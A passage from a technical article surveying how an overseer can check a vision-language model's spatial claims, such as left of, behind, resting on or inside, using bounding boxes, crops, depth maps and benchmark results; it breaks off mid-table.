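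The gap is smaller in *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), where models answer questions about real rooms, often after imagining a change such as moving a chair. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 45.7% on directions from the camera, 39.4% on directions from an object and 49.9% on directions fixed to the room, so the environment-centred frame was not the hardest. These averages also reflect the difficulty of imagining the change, so they are a poor guide to how well a model describes a photograph as it is.

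Stronger models also have trouble with unfamiliar viewpoints. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions that people can answer at a glance. The "alien viewpoint" questions ask about a scene from a position other than the camera's. At their higher effort settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 44% to 46% on these questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40% to 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 48% at medium effort to 38% at high effort, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. People scored 94.9% on the broader category that includes these questions.

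Guo and colleagues also sorted the models' failures by cause. On the alien-viewpoint questions, misreading which way something faced caused 28% of failures, while using the wrong viewpoint caused only 9%. This suggests that models more often lack the right evidence than use the wrong viewpoint. The problem may be smaller than these results suggest for an overseer with a crop, because they removed any question that a sharp crop would make obvious.

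Reading the facing direction correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% on questions about orientation but only 31.4% on questions about perspective. People scored over 90% on both. An AI overseer could avoid the difficulty with perspective by reading the facing direction from the crop and computing the answer with the formula above.

### Making the claim name its frame

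The simplest remedy is to require the model to name the frame in every claim. "The ball is left of the person" would become either "the ball is left of the person in the picture" or "the ball is on the person's own left". The boxes are enough to show that the first claim is false. Checking the second also requires knowing which way the person faces, so the claim should include that, as in "the person faces the camera, and the ball is on their left". The overseer can then check the facing direction against the crop and the positions against the boxes.

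A model can also describe the scene in both frames. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions such as "Where is the plant?" from the observer's viewpoint and from the reference object's. For their first 500 examples, a program worked out directions from the observer's viewpoint by comparing the centres of the boxes. Directions from the object's viewpoint were particularly prone to error because they depended on which way the object faced, which the centres of boxes don't show, and people had to correct them by hand.

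Naming the frame makes a claim easier to check, but it may not make the model more accurate. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (2026) tested whether models could locate things from the viewpoint of an observer in the scene. Some questions identified the observer, while others required the model to infer who or what it was. Identifying the observer changed the average error by at most 0.012, which is small compared with GPT-5.4's error of about 0.31. Giving GPT-5.4 the observer's actual view helped much more, reducing its error to 0.189.

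*Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a system that fixes the frame of reference before it measures anything. A vision-language model first writes down the frame and what to measure in it. It can base the frame on an object, a camera, or the direction from one place to another. For example, if the question says that an oven is north of a sink, the line from the sink to the oven defines north. Later steps can't change the frame, which is meant to stop the model from switching back to the camera's viewpoint.

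The system then uses separate programs to find the objects, reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and estimate which way things face. It calculates the answer with code that uses a fixed set of checked formulas. The frame has to be stated precisely, because an object's front is not always the direction its user faces. Someone washing their hands faces the sink, so the system reverses the sink's direction to get the person's.

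Chen, Lu and colleagues report that their method improved several vision-language models by about 37% on average. The method adds measuring tools as well as the fixed frame, so we can't tell from this figure how much the frame alone contributed. An overseer could copy the first stage without seeing the image, since it requires only a clearly stated frame, but every step the system uses to find the facing direction depends on pixels.

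### The patient's left

A system for checking claims about CT scans shows how well box coordinates can work when the frame is fixed, and what can go wrong if a reader assumes a different one. Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification*, designed it to answer questions such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?" about a single slice through the abdomen. It works in four stages:

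1. A language component turns the question into a subject, a relation and a reference object.
2. A matching step links the two names to the 61 anatomical structures that the detector knows.
3. The detector draws a box around each structure.
4. A fixed rule compares the centres of the boxes and answers yes or no.

The last stage uses no pixels, so it is close to the overseer's task. The main difference is that its boxes come from a detector trained on these structures, not from the model whose claim is being checked.

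The best version answered 94.1% of 938 questions correctly. The vision-language model inside it, Qwen2-VL, scored 51.6% when it answered directly, about the same as guessing. Qwen2-VL is an old and small model, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do alone. Of the system's 55 errors, 28 came from imprecise boxes, 15 from misreading the question and 12 from failing to find a structure. None came from a borderline arrangement, but the benchmark made those unlikely by using only structures at least 50 pixels apart.

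For the system, "left" means the left of the picture, not the patient's left. In the standard view of a CT slice, the patient's right side appears on the left of the picture. The liver is normally on the patient's right, so it appears to the left of the spleen. The system would answer yes to "Is the liver left of the spleen?", while a doctor thinking of the patient's left would answer no.

The benchmark, from *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025), scores answers by where organs appear in the picture. It uses randomly rotated and flipped slices so that models cannot rely on knowing where organs usually are. GPT-4o seems to have relied on that knowledge anyway, since its answers to left-right questions agreed with the picture 50.6% of the time and with normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. Answers based on normal anatomy can also be wrong about the patient's left, because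 some patients' organs are reversed or displaced.

To check a claim about the patient's left, the overseer would need to know how the slice was turned or flipped. In the standard view, the overseer only has to reverse the rule for "left". If someone had rotated the slice by 90 degrees, the patient's left-right axis would run up and down the picture, and the overseer would have to compare rows instead of columns.

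## Can two boxes show that one object is behind another?

The model also output the claim that the ball is behind the person. To an English speaker judging from the camera's viewpoint, this means the ball is further from the camera than the person is. The two boxes alone can't show whether this is true. To judge it from the boxes, the overseer also has to assume something about the floor or the objects' real sizes, and a small change to either assumption can reverse the answer.

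### Why a box doesn't fix an object's distance

The earlier formula for an object's column treats the camera as a pinhole, through which light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line to the picture. A point's column depends on X/Z, its distance to the right of the camera's axis divided by its depth. Its row works the same way. If the point is Y metres below the axis, the focal length is f pixels and the axis meets the picture at row r, the point appears at

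row = r + f × Y/Z

Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number k for every point of the ball makes the ball k times as large and k times as far away. Because kX/kZ equals X/Z and kY/kZ equals Y/Z, every point appears in the same place in the image as before, so the ball's box doesn't change.

With a focal length of 800 pixels, the ball's 60-pixel box fits a 12 cm ball at a depth of 1.6 metres, a 24 cm ball at 3.2 metres and a 48 cm ball at 6.4 metres. If the person is 3 metres away, the smallest ball is in front of the person and the other two are behind, so the box coordinates alone don't determine whether the ball is behind the person. Any rule that uses only those eight coordinates, whether it is a line of arithmetic or a trained neural network, gets the same input for all three balls, so it must give the same answer for all three and be wrong for at least one.

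The proof needs an extra step if the objects overlap in the picture and the boxes surround only their visible parts. Bringing a partly hidden object to the front would uncover more of it, which might enlarge its box. But the boxes don't record shape, so an object shaped like just the visible part could replace it without changing the box.

Whole photographs have a related ambiguity, because scenes of different sizes can produce identical images (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*). A doll's house can look the same as a real house. But scaling a whole scene doesn't change which objects are in front of which. Changing that order means scaling one object and not the others, which usually changes something visible in a photograph, such as where the object's shadow falls.

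The proof also allows the ball to be any size, but real basketballs are all about the same size. The overseer knows the objects' names and may know that both objects stand on the same floor.

### The floor rule

Suppose that the camera is level and h metres above a flat floor. Every point on the floor is then h metres below the camera's axis, so Y = h. If the horizon is at row y0 and an object standing on the floor has its bottom edge at row y, the projection formula becomes y = y0 + f × h/Z. Solving for the depth gives

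Z = f × h / (y − y0)

For the example, let f be 800 pixels, h be 1.5 metres and y0 be row 300. A level camera's horizon would normally be at the centre row, 400, so suppose that somebody has trimmed 200 rows off the top of a taller picture. The person's box ends at row 700 and the ball's at row 670:

- person: 800 × 1.5 / 400 = 3.0 metres
- ball: 800 × 1.5 / 370 = 3.24 metres

The ball is therefore behind the person, as the model claimed.

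The overseer doesn't need the camera's height or focal length to get this order. Both depths have the same numerator, so the object whose bottom edge is lower in the picture is nearer. Tilting the camera up or down multiplies both depths by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order. Leaning the camera sideways can reverse the order, but here it would take a lean of about 11 degrees. Box errors with a standard deviation of 10 pixels per edge would reverse a true difference of 30 rows about 2% of the time.

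The assumption that both objects touch the floor matters much more. If the ball is 20 cm above the floor, its lowest point is only 1.3 metres below the camera, and its depth is 800 × 1.3 / 370, or 2.81 metres, which puts it in front of the person. Any height above about 11 cm reverses the order, which could happen if the ball is bouncing or resting on a step.

The person's box can cause the same problem. If a bench hides the person's legs and the visible box ends at row 600, the rule puts the person 4.0 metres away, and the ball appears to be in front. For objects on a ceiling, the rule is reversed, because the nearer of two ceiling lamps appears higher in the picture.

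A long object also has more than one depth. The bottom of the table's box is at row 720, so the table's front legs are 2.86 metres away, nearer than the person. If the table is 80 cm deep, its centre is 3.26 metres away, further than the person. "The person is behind the table" is therefore true if the speaker meant the table's front edge but false if they meant its centre, and the boxes don't show which they meant.

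### How often is the lower object nearer?

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested the floor rule on computer-generated scenes and photographs. In the generated scenes, where every object stood on one flat floor, the lower object was nearer in all 480 comparisons. Dan warns that this result isn't a general theorem. The camera looked down on the floor, and the two objects' depths always differed by at least 15%, about twice the difference between the ball and the person.

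The photographs came from CV-Bench, a test that asks which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. The object with the lower box was nearer in 85.3% of 600 questions. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the objects' centres and left out pairs at almost the same height in the picture. Among the remaining pairs, the lower object was nearer in about 85% of the CV-Bench questions and 88% of those in another test, EmbSpatial-Bench.

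A rule that is right 85% of the time may sound useful, but the models whose claims the overseer is checking do better. On the same 600 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 98.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 95.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7%. Their mistakes were also concentrated on the photographs where the lower object was further away, which is where the rule fails. There were only two possible answers, so Dan's counts show what would happen if an overseer rejected every answer that broke the rule:

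| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 12 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 26 | 6 | 68 |

For Opus, the overseer would reject 79 correct answers to catch two mistakes. Applying the rule only to things that normally stand on the floor, such as people and tables, should reduce false alarms, but probably not enough to make a rejection reliable. The overseer can still use the rule to choose which claims to look into.

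The models don't rely only on the rule. Dan also placed objects on pedestals, so that the lower object was sometimes further away, and the three models answered correctly in 47 of 48 such cases. Their errors on photographs may therefore come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on. Earlier and smaller models depended more on height in the picture. Min and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large openly available model, scored 73.3% on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions that fit the rule and 41.7% on those that broke it.

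In another of Dan's experiments, which is close to the overseer's task, the models received no image, only text giving each object's box, the point where it met the ground, its number of visible pixels and the fraction of it that other objects hid. They judged 80% to 86% of statements correctly. The statements covered five relations, including which object was taller and whether two objects touched. A simple program using the same numbers made no mistakes on 120 "closer" statements. But the prompt told the models that everything rested on flat ground, and the overseer isn't told this about the ball.

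### The size rule

An object of real size H at depth Z covers f × H/Z pixels, so

depth = f × real size / size in pixels

The ball's box is 60 pixels wide. If it is a 24 cm basketball, its depth is 800 × 0.24 / 60, or 3.2 metres. If it is a 22 cm soccer ball, its depth is 2.93 metres. The person is 3.0 metres away by the floor rule, so a basketball would be behind the person and a soccer ball would be in front, although the two balls differ in size by only 2 cm.

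| Assumption about the ball | Ball's depth | Position |
|---|---|---|
| It rests on the floor | 3.24 m | Behind the person |
| It is 20 cm above the floor | 2.81 m | In front of the person |
| It is a 24 cm basketball | 3.20 m | Behind the person |
| It is a 22 cm football | 2.93 m | In front of the person |

The model's label was only "ball", which leaves both sizes possible. Even if the label had been "basketball", the overseer would have to trust that the model had recognised the right kind of ball. The box must also be accurate. If the basketball's box were 64 pixels wide instead of 60, the ball's calculated depth would be exactly 3.0 metres.

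The person's size is also uncertain. A box 465 pixels high fits a person 1.60 metres tall at a depth of 2.75 metres or one 1.90 metres tall at 3.27 metres. Both of the ball's possible depths, 2.93 and 3.20 metres, fall within that range. So even an overseer who knows which kind of ball it is can't settle the claim by applying the size rule to both objects.

Names help more when the boxes differ greatly in size. Suppose the picture contained a second adult whose box was 100 pixels high. If adults are between 1.5 and 2.0 metres tall, the first is 2.6 to 3.4 metres away and the second is 12 to 16 metres away. The second is further away whatever the focal length, because changing it scales both depths equally. The overseer would still be wrong if the second "person" were a figurine, or if a wall hid most of a real person.

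If we don't know what the two objects are, the sizes of their boxes are poor evidence of which one is behind the other. In Dan's photographs, the object with the larger box was nearer only 59.5% of the time. A lorry can be much further away than a bicycle and still have a larger box.

The overseer can also use each rule to check the other. By the floor rule, the person is 3.0 metres away, and a 465-pixel box at that distance implies a height of 1.74 metres, which is plausible. If the overseer had assumed that the horizon was at row 400, the person would be 4.0 metres away and 2.3 metres tall, which suggests a mistake. The same check works for the ball. A basketball at 3.2 metres would be about 2 cm off the floor, close enough to be resting on it, whereas a football at 2.93 metres would be about 14 cm up. If the overseer could establish that the ball was on the floor, a football would be unlikely.

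An AI overseer should probably do these calculations with the coordinates instead of judging from a drawing of the boxes. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and a version of Gemini 2.5, on pictures that isolated individual depth cues. The models' average accuracy was 54% with height in the picture, 54% with relative size and 51% with familiar size, where guessing gives 50%. Two rectangles on a blank page would offer little more than these cues.

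### Overlapping boxes and hidden edges

An object that hides part of another must be nearer at that spot. This evidence, called occlusion, requires no assumptions about the floor or size. Van Dijk and de Croon note in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) that it gives the order of the objects but not their distances.

Boxes can sometimes rule out occlusion. If two full-extent boxes don't overlap, neither object hides any part of the other. The ball's box and the person's are 50 columns apart, so occlusion can't support the model's claim. Visible boxes are less informative, because they may not overlap even when one object hides part of the other. For example, a person's visible box may end exactly where the bench in front of them begins.

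Overlapping boxes don't prove occlusion, because most objects leave the corners of their boxes empty. A ball fills only π/4, or about 79%, of its square box. Suppose two balls have boxes 60 pixels wide, and the second is 50 pixels to the right of the first and 50 pixels lower. The boxes share a 10-by-10-pixel square, but the balls don't overlap, because their centres are about 71 pixels apart and would have to be less than 60 apart.

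If the outlines meet, a union crop usually shows which object is in front, because the nearer object's outline continues unbroken while the further object's outline stops where they meet. This settles the order only at that spot. For example, the forearms of someone sitting on the far side of a table may hide part of the tabletop while the tabletop hides their knees.

A union crop can also show whether an object touches the floor when nothing is hidden. If the ball is on the floor, its shadow should meet its lower edge near row 670. If the ball is 20 cm up and lit from directly above, its shadow should be centred near row 727. The union crop of the ball and the person ends at row 700, so the overseer might see no shadow beneath the ball and would need a slightly larger crop to be sure.

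Computers can look for occlusion without the photograph itself if they have each object's mask, meaning the exact set of pixels that the object occupies. Saleh and Vámossy (2022), in *BBBD*, describe a program that does this without any training. It first finds the rectangle that the two boxes share. If there is none, or if the two masks don't collide inside it, the program reports no occlusion. Otherwise it has to decide which object is in front. If one box is entirely inside the other, it chooses the object with the smaller box. If not, it chooses the object with more pixels in the shared rectangle. (One sentence in the paper reverses this last rule, but the algorithm and the illustration agree on it.)

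On a standard collection of photographs, the program correctly identified which object was in front 69.5% of the time. Always choosing the lower object scored 65.4%, and always choosing the larger one scored 61.4%. The masks added only about four percentage points to what an overseer could achieve by comparing the objects' vertical positions in the picture. The program was better at detecting whether an object was partly hidden, scoring 73.1%, but always answering "yes" would have scored about 55%.

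Saleh and Vámossy acknowledge that counting pixels in the shared rectangle doesn't always give the right order. A person behind thin railings may fill more of the rectangle than the railings do, so the program would put the person in front. The rule about smaller boxes has a similar weakness, since a bird in a cage has a smaller box than the cage but is behind the bars. A current vision-language model given the union crop would probably avoid both mistakes, because the crop would show the railings and the bars.

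### What a depth map adds

A depth map gives an estimated depth for every pixel in a photograph. Programs can now produce one from a single image, using cues such as perspective, shading and surface texture.

Some of these programs estimate depth in metres. Others estimate only relative depth, so the scale is unknown, and sometimes an unknown constant is added to every depth as well. Either kind is enough to judge whether one object is behind another, because multiplying all the depths by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change their order.

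The order is also easier to estimate than the distance. The program in *FoundationGeo* (2026) estimated depths in metres with an average error of 22.4% on the HAMMER test, the best result among the programs compared. When Liu and colleagues used the true depths to correct the scale and constant offset in their survey, the average error was only 2.5%. Most of the original error therefore affected the whole picture in the same way.

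In photographs of ordinary rooms, the best program in the survey had an average error of 3.4% after this correction. The depths of the ball and the person differ by about 8%, so a good depth map would probably get their order right. On frames from an animated film, the lowest average error was 28.6%.

*One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured depth order directly, by testing whether programs could tell which of two points in a picture is nearer. The best program, Depth Anything V2-L, was right 96.9% of the time. The leading vision-language models have similar scores on CV-Bench, although the two tests use different pictures. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models* (Azad, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o scored 54.6% on true-or-false questions about depth and height,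 compared with 98% for people.

Putting many objects in order is harder than comparing two. In an example from *DepthEvidence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked seven objects in a street by their distance from the camera. It placed a pillar in front of two shopping carts that were actually nearer. The ranking was wrong, but 19 of the 21 pairs were in the right order.

Glass causes a different problem, because a pixel can show both a window and what is behind it, but a depth map stores only one depth per pixel. Xu and colleagues collected 1,378 pairs of points whose depth order reverses depending on whether depth is measured to the glass or to the background. Depth Anything V2-L matched the order for the glass 65.3% of the time, while the previous version's large model matched the order for the background 95.2% of the time. Two good programs can therefore disagree about what is behind what because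 each is right about a different surface.

The overseer also needs to know which pixels the depth came from. The table's box includes the space between its legs, so averaging depth over the whole box would mix the table's depth with that of the wall behind it. Averaging over the table's mask avoids this.

An AI overseer may do better with a few depths written as numbers than with a depth map. Dan gave three models the generated images along with either each object's depth as text or a colour-coded depth map. The text raised GPT-5.5's accuracy over the five relations from 78.5% to 88.8%, while the map raised it only to 78.7%. Opus and Gemini also did better with the numbers than with the map.

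### 3D boxes

A 3D box describes where an object is in the room. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Spatial Tuning*, trained a vision-language model to produce one from a photograph as nine numbers: three for the centre, three for the lengths of the sides and three for the rotation. The overseer can then judge whether one object is behind another by comparing the depths of their boxes' centres.

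Different lenses make such boxes harder to learn, because doubling the focal length doubles an object's size in the picture, just as halving its distance does. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by converting every image to the view of one virtual camera with a fixed field of view.

Small errors in 3D boxes can still reverse the order of nearby objects. During training, Yang and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured like IoU but with volumes, was above 0.25. A box around a 24 cm ball could be 14 cm too near and still pass, and a box around a person 30 cm thick could be almost 18 cm too far away. The ball and the person are 24 cm apart in depth, so two boxes that pass could wrongly put the ball in front.

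The overseer can project a 3D box back onto the image and compare it with the 2D box, but this won't reveal every mistake. If the model makes an object twice as large and puts it twice as far away, the projection doesn't change. To catch the error, the overseer would have to notice that the object's size is wrong, for example that a basketball is listed as 48 cm wide when a real one is about 24 cm.

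### Trusting the tool

Depth maps and 3D boxes have to come from a program that sees the image, so an overseer who uses them is trusting that program. The depths are an independent check if they come from a program other than the model that made the claim. That program could also run on the smart glasses and send the overseer only two depths, which would keep the photograph private.

If the model and the depth program are each right about the order 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 6% of cases, and the model will be wrong in half of those. When they agree, both will be wrong only about once in 1,000 cases. The overseer should treat a disagreement as a reason to ask for more evidence, not as proof that the model is wrong.

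However, the errors of depth programs and vision-language models may not be independent, because both can rely on the same cues. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs to test how MonoDepth, an older depth program, estimated distance. The estimate changed roughly as it should when they changed only a car's vertical position in the picture, but stayed the same when they changed only its size. The program was in effect using the floor rule, and tilting the camera disturbed its estimates.

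Today's depth programs are much better, and they may use other cues. But in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) found that misleading height and size still shift the answers of vision-language models. Even when a model's answer was wrong, the researchers could often recover the correct order from its internal representations of the two objects. An overseer with access to the model's internals could compare that order with the claim, although this too would depend on the model having processed the photograph correctly.

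## Can boxes or crops show that one object rests on, supports or contains another?

The model's two remaining claims are that the mug is on the table and that the table supports the mug. These sound alike, but words such as "on" and "over" can describe several relations. A painting over a bed hangs on the wall and doesn't touch the bed, while a blanket over a bed lies on it. The overseer has to know which relation a claim refers to before checking it.

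### Above, touching, resting on, supporting and inside

- A is above B if A is higher and at least partly over B on a floor plan.
- A touches B if their surfaces share at least one point.
- A rests on B if they touch and B carries some of A's weight from below.
- B supports A if B carries some of A's weight in any way, including from the side or through a third object.
- A is inside B if A lies within the space that B encloses.

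| A | B | A above B | Touching | A rests on B | B supports A | A inside B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting on a bedroom wall | Bed below it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Blanket | Bed it covers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Painting | Wall it hangs on | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mug on a saucer | Table under the saucer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Goldfish | Bowl it swims in | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

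Tests of AI models differ in how they define support and containment. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) defines support as holding up an object or bearing its weight. But its "containment" questions cover objects that are inside, on top of or within the bounds of something else, so a mug on a table would count as contained.

### What two boxes can rule out

If two objects touch, they share a point in the room, and the camera maps that point to a single place in the picture. Full-extent boxes include hidden parts, so this place is inside both boxes. Two full-extent boxes that share no point therefore contradict any claim that the objects touch.

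In the example scene, the mug's box ends at column 252 and the person's begins at column 450, so the person isn't holding the mug. The ball's box is 50 columns from the person's, so the person isn't touching the ball either. A gap between two boxes rules out contact, but an overlap can't confirm it, because a person standing three metres behind the table could have a box that overlaps the table's.

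The test can fail at the edge of the picture. If two people's feet touch just below the bottom edge, their boxes might not meet, because both boxes end where the photograph does.

Resting on something requires contact, so the same test can contradict "the mug rests on the table", but not "the table supports the mug". The table can support the mug through another object. Suppose the camera from the floor-rule example, 1.5 metres above the floor, photographs a mug on a 10 cm stack of books at the back of a 75 cm high table, 3.6 metres away. The mug's box would end near row 444 and the table's would begin at row 465, so the boxes wouldn't meet. Most people would still accept that the mug was on the table.

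Containment also has a one-way test, which can rule out that one object is wholly inside another but can't confirm it. The test uses an object's convex outline, the shape a tightly stretched rubber sheet would make around it. A bowl's convex outline includes its hollow, and every point inside the outline lies between points of the bowl. A photograph keeps straight lines straight, so these points also lie between points of the bowl in the picture. The bowl's box contains all the bowl's points and everything between them, so if an apple is wholly inside the convex outline, its full-extent box must be inside the bowl's box. If the apple's box sticks out, some of the apple is outside the bowl's convex outline.

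If the model had claimed that the mug was in the table's drawer, this test would be evidence against the claim, because the mug's box extends three rows above the table's. But three rows is within the likely error, so a cautious overseer would call the claim undetermined. The test also applies only to complete containment. People say that flowers are "in" a vase and a spoon is "in" a mug even though both stick out.

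Both tests can fail when bounding boxes cover only the visible parts of objects. If a bin stood between the person and the ball, it could hide a foot touching the ball. The person's visible box would stop short of the ball, and the overseer would wrongly rule out contact. The containment test could fail if a cat sat in an open cardboard box with a towel over the box's back and sides. Only the front panel would show, from row 500 down, but a camera looking in from above might see the cat from row 480 down. The cat's bounding box would then extend above the container's visible box, even though the cat was entirely inside.

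Dan found the same problem with outlines in the computer-generated scenes described earlier. Whenever two touching objects appeared separate, a third object covered the space between them. The overseer should therefore treat a gap as evidence against contact only if the boxes cover each object's full extent, or if nothing stands in front of the gap.

### Why no pair of boxes confirms support

The mug's box is 26 rows high and ends at row 488. With the same camera, the box fits a mug about 10 cm tall and 3.2 metres away, with its base 75 cm above the floor. The table is 75 cm high and extends from about 2.9 to 3.6 metres away, so this mug would be standing on it. But the box fits a 5 cm toy cup 1.6 metres away equally well. The cup's base would be 1.12 metres above the floor and more than a metre in front of the table, so someone would have to be holding it.

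The label "mug" makes the toy cup less likely, but a 9 cm mug would produce the same box at 2.77 metres, with its base 85 cm above the floor. It would be in the air about 9 cm in front of the table, perhaps in a hand missing from the model's output. The table supports the mug in one arrangement and not in the others, so the boxes don't determine whether either of the model's claims is true.

A common shortcut is to say that A rests on B if the bottom of A is close to the top of B. Keshavarzi, Afolabi and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Scene Augmentation and Synthesis via GSACNet*, used this rule in a program that places virtual furniture in scanned rooms. B supports A if

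0 < height of A's bottom − height of B's top < τ

where τ is a small tolerance to allow for errors in the boxes. These are 3D boxes with real heights, so the top of a plain table's box is the tabletop. The formula compares only heights, and the program checks separately whether two objects overlap on the floor plan.

The same rule fails with flat boxes when the camera looks down on the table, because the top of the table's box is then the back edge of the tabletop. In the example, the tabletop extends from row 465 at the back to row 510 at the front. The mug stands in the middle of the table with its base at row 488, 23 rows below the top of the table's box, so the rule would reject it with a tolerance of 10 rows. With a tolerance of 45 rows, the rule would accept a mug anywhere on the table, but also a clock on the wall behind the table.

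The rule works best when the camera is level with the tabletop, because the whole surface then appears as a line. It works less well with smart glasses on a standing adult, which are far above most tables. The rule can fail for chairs even in 3D, because the top of a chair's box is usually the top of its back. If the seat is 45 cm high and the back reaches 90 cm, a cushion on the seat would be 45 cm too low for the rule.

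### Inferring support from depth images

Programs do better with an image that records the depth of each pixel as well as its colour. Much of the research uses NYU Depth V2, a dataset that Silberman, Hoiem and colleagues introduced in 2012 in *Indoor Segmentation and Support Inference from RGBD Images*. It contains 1,449 images of 464 indoor scenes, taken with a Kinect depth camera. People outlined 35,064 objects and marked what supports them, either from below, like a table under a cup, or from behind, like a wall behind a picture.

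Silberman and colleagues tested a simple rule based on positions in the picture. After a classifier had found the floor, the program counted any object completely surrounded by another as supported from behind by the surrounding object. Otherwise, it counted whatever was directly below the object in the picture as the support. An overseer with boxes for every object could try something similar, although without the exact outlines.

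Their main method is an energy model. It gives a cost to each possible set of answers for the whole room and looks for the cheapest set. The cost depends on several things:

- A trained classifier estimates how likely each pair of objects is to be in a support relation.
- Some kinds of support are rarer than others. Furniture often supports small objects, but small objects seldom support furniture.
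- A gap between the object's lowest point and its supporter's highest point adds to the cost. For support from behind, the horizontal distance counts instead.
- Everything except the floor must have a support, and the floor should be the lowest surface.

The model can also predict that something hidden or outside the picture supports the object, so it doesn't have to choose a visible object.

*On Support Relations and Semantic Scene Graphs* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2016) kept this approach but replaced Silberman's four groups (ground, furniture, small objects, and structures such as walls) with 32 named types of object and three groups for the rest. Its model learned how often each type supports each other type, and also used the type of room. The table shows the percentage of supporters that each method identified correctly on NYU Depth V2. The stricter scores also require the correct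 direction of support, from below or from behind.

| Method | Human outlines: supporter | Human outlines: supporter and direction | Automatic outlines: supporter | Automatic outlines: supporter and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the picture | 63.9 | 50.7 | 22.1 | 19.4 |
| Silberman and colleagues | 75.9 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 54.5 |
| Liao and colleagues | 88.4 | 82.1 | 65.7 | 61.5 |

Depth and physical constraints helped, but finding the objects mattered at least as much. Every method lost at least 18 percentage points when a program had to find the objects by itself. In one of Liao's examples, the program missed the arm of a lamp and concluded that the wall was holding the lamp up. In one of Silberman's, the program mistook a rug for the floor and so chose the wrong supports for the walls and the bed. An overseer can make the same kind of mistake when the model has left an object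 out.

These older programs also assumed that each object has one supporter. Ma and Wei (2024), in *On Support Relations Inference and Scene Hierarchy Graph Construction from Point Cloud*, allowed several. Their program finds flat surfaces in a depth image and decides whether neighbouring surfaces belong to one object or to two objects, one supporting the other. It identified these local support connections with 0.83 accuracy on 111 images of cluttered tables. Many of its errors came from objects that hid one another. In one scene, it split a partly hidden cup into two objects and found no visible supporter for one of them.

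### Testing whether the pile would stand

Another approach is to calculate the forces. Zhang, Ge and Renz (2019), in *Support Relation Analysis for Objects in Multiple View RGB-D Images*, combined depth images taken from several sides of a pile of objects. Their program fills in the parts that no camera saw, finds where the objects touch and looks for contact forces that would keep everything still:

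A × f + w = 0

Here f lists the unknown forces, w describes the objects' weights, and A describes the directions of the forces and their turning effects. Surfaces can push but not pull, and friction can't exceed a fixed multiple of the push. To test whether one object is holding up another, the program removes the forces between them and looks for a solution again. If there is none, the first object is a "core supporter" of the second.

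The program was 72.5% accurate on seven scenes from earlier research, compared with 65.0% for the better of two earlier methods. On five warehouse scenes with piles of parcels, it was 68.2% accurate. These tests are small, but the program used no prior information about the objects.

A core supporter can be on top of the object it supports. If a plank sticks out over the edge of a table and a heavy book holds down its inner end, the book rests on the plank, but the plank would fall without the book, so the book is a core supporter of the plank. The program found a similar case, in which an object on top helped to keep the one below it stable. The definition can leave out real supports. If a shelf has five brackets and would stay up on any four, no bracket is a core supporter, although all five may carry weight.

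Stability alone doesn't show which support claims are true. In *φ-Scene*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt photographed scenes in a physics simulator, placing each object after the objects supporting it. When they replaced the supports inferred by an AI model with guesses based only on the objects' heights, the rebuilt scenes were about as stable as before but looked less like the photographs, because the objects had settled in stable but wrong positions.

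The AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the photograph, the objects' outlines and estimated 3D boxes. On 20 scenes with many contacts, its F1 score was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the height rule. F1 combines the share of reported supports that are real with the share of real supports that are reported. The model's advantage was greatest for objects that leaned or had several supports. However, when it couldn't tell what was supporting an object, it was instructed to assume, with low confidence, that the object rested on the ground. An overseer should call such a claim undetermined instead.

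### Support2Sim

The most detailed recent method comes from Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Support2Sim*, which also turns a photograph into a physical simulation. A vision-language model first lists the objects, and another program outlines them. The model then sees the original photograph beside a copy with numbered outlines, and describes how the objects are related. It has four main options:

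- "Rests on" means that the other object carries some of the first one's weight.
- "Leans against" means that the other object braces it from the side.
- "Inside" means that the other object contains it, which doesn't by itself imply support.
- "Touches" means contact without clear support or bracing.

The model marks each relation as visible, inferred or unclear, and gives a brief reason. Its instructions state that closeness or overlapping outlines don't establish contact. In one scene, the model reported that a spoon rested on two dishes and marked both contacts as visible, because the spoon's head lay across one dish and its handle reached the rim of the other.

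An overseer could ask for claims in the same form, such as "The mug rests on the table, and the contact is visible" or "The mug rests on the table, inferred". A crop should show the contact in the first case but may show nothing useful in the second.

Chopra and colleagues tested five models on 16 scenes, five times each, and compared the answers with supports that people had reviewed.

| Model | Reported supports that were real (%) | Real supports reported (%) | F1 (%) | Every supporter correct, for objects with several (%) |
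|---|---|---|---|---|
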